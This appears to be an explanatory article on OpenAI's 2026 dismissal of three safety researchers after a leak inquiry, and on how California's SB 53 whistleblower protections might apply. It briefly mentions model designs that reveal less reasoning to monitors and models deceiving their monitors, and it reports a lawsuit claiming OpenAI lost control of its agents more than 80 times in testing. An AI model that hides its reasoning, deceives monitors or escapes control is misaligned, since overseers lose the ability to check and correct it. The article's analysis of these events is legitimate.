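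In the summer of 2026 some people in the industry discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a draft proposal urging companies not to adopt these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a senior executive and a board member, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

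Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says he raised concerns internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI allowed a limited investigation, and METR contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

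On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak, and its security staff called in several employees, including the three. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source and asked to see the employees' Signal messages with him. Some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear after a time.

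About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking secrets. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

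Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, but it had not done so, and in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves unclear what OpenAI thought Wang had done wrong.

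On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors, including the Safety and Security Committee, and to its Safety Advisory Group. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators. They also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied the next day in a note, which Financial Express reprinted in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its inquiry had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. It agreed with them about monitoring and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It also wrote, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns."

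### How strong is each account?

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate. Model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and even Anthropic's much more generous terms don't let METR see model architecture. Greenblatt had publicly argued against the direction the article described and was in contact with people who knew about the designs. Disappearing messages also removed evidence that could have supported either side. Korbak says many people in Silicon Valley use them as an ordinary security precaution, but OpenAI had not approved Signal for this work. The company says Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

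The researchers' account also has support. Two of them had permission to speak to the outsider or had been assigned to work with him. OpenAI has not published an example of a secret that any of them revealed, and the three say the company never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Late in October the company referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but gave no details. Employers often have good reasons to keep such matters private, but in this case the silence leaves other staff unable to tell which conversations with evaluators are safe.

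All three were outspoken about safety, but this is weaker evidence that OpenAI wanted to silence critics than it may look. An inquiry into a leak to an outside safety researcher will naturally concentrate on staff who talk to such researchers, and those staff tend to want more outside scrutiny. OpenAI could have ended up with these three suspects without any such motive. For the same reason, even honest leak inquiries will fall heavily on the staff whom outside evaluators most need to talk to.

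OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

### Applying SB 53 to the public facts

OpenAI is clearly a large frontier developer. Korbak was probably a covered employee, because he helped investigate a serious incident. Balesni's work on monitoring models probably qualifies too, since SB 53 lists hidden deception of a developer as an incident. Too little is known about Wang's exact duties to be as confident about her.

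A bigger problem for the researchers is who received their reports. METR and Greenblatt are not on SB 53's list of recipients, so Korbak would not establish a violation just by proving that OpenAI dismissed him for talking to METR. His stronger argument would be his own claim that the real reason was the concerns he had been raising inside the company for months. Balesni probably reached people with authority over him when he messaged a channel that included Pachocki and when he talked with a senior executive. It is less certain that the director he talked with had such authority, because one director does not normally have individual authority over employees, though the board as a whole has authority over the company. The October letter cannot have caused dismissals that came a week before it.

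A court would then have to look at what the researchers said. A general argument that future models should remain readable might be too broad to reveal a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A warning, with evidence, that a particular model could deceive its monitors would fit that description much better. The researchers could also qualify by reporting that OpenAI was breaking its own framework, but they have not clearly said this in public. If they gave a specific warning, the court would probably find their belief reasonable, because experts from several companies signed the 2025 paper and OpenAI's leaders share the concern.

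The cause of the dismissals is the hardest question for outsiders to settle. The researchers would have to show that protected reports contributed to OpenAI's decision, and the company would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The inquiry's findings, internal messages about the decision and OpenAI's treatment of other employees who used Signal could help answer the question. None of this evidence is public, and none of the three researchers appears to have brought a legal claim that would force OpenAI to produce it.

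### The effect on other employees

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI's account is correct. Staff saw the company dismiss Korbak, its main contact with METR, and they do not know what he did wrong. Korbak has asked companies to write clear rules on how employees may interact with auditors. Such rules would also help OpenAI, because it could cite the specific rule an employee had broken.

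In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concluded more broadly that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since tried to change that by suing OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The claims concern how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public, so a ruling on them would not in itself decide whether the dismissals were lawful.

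California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively and been transparent, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

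If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, employees could tell him what OpenAI has left out. He is one of the recipients named in SB 53, so a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company had failed to report an incident, or had misled the public about catastrophic risks, could go to him without its permission. The employee would still have to trust that a court would later agree on all five parts of the claim.
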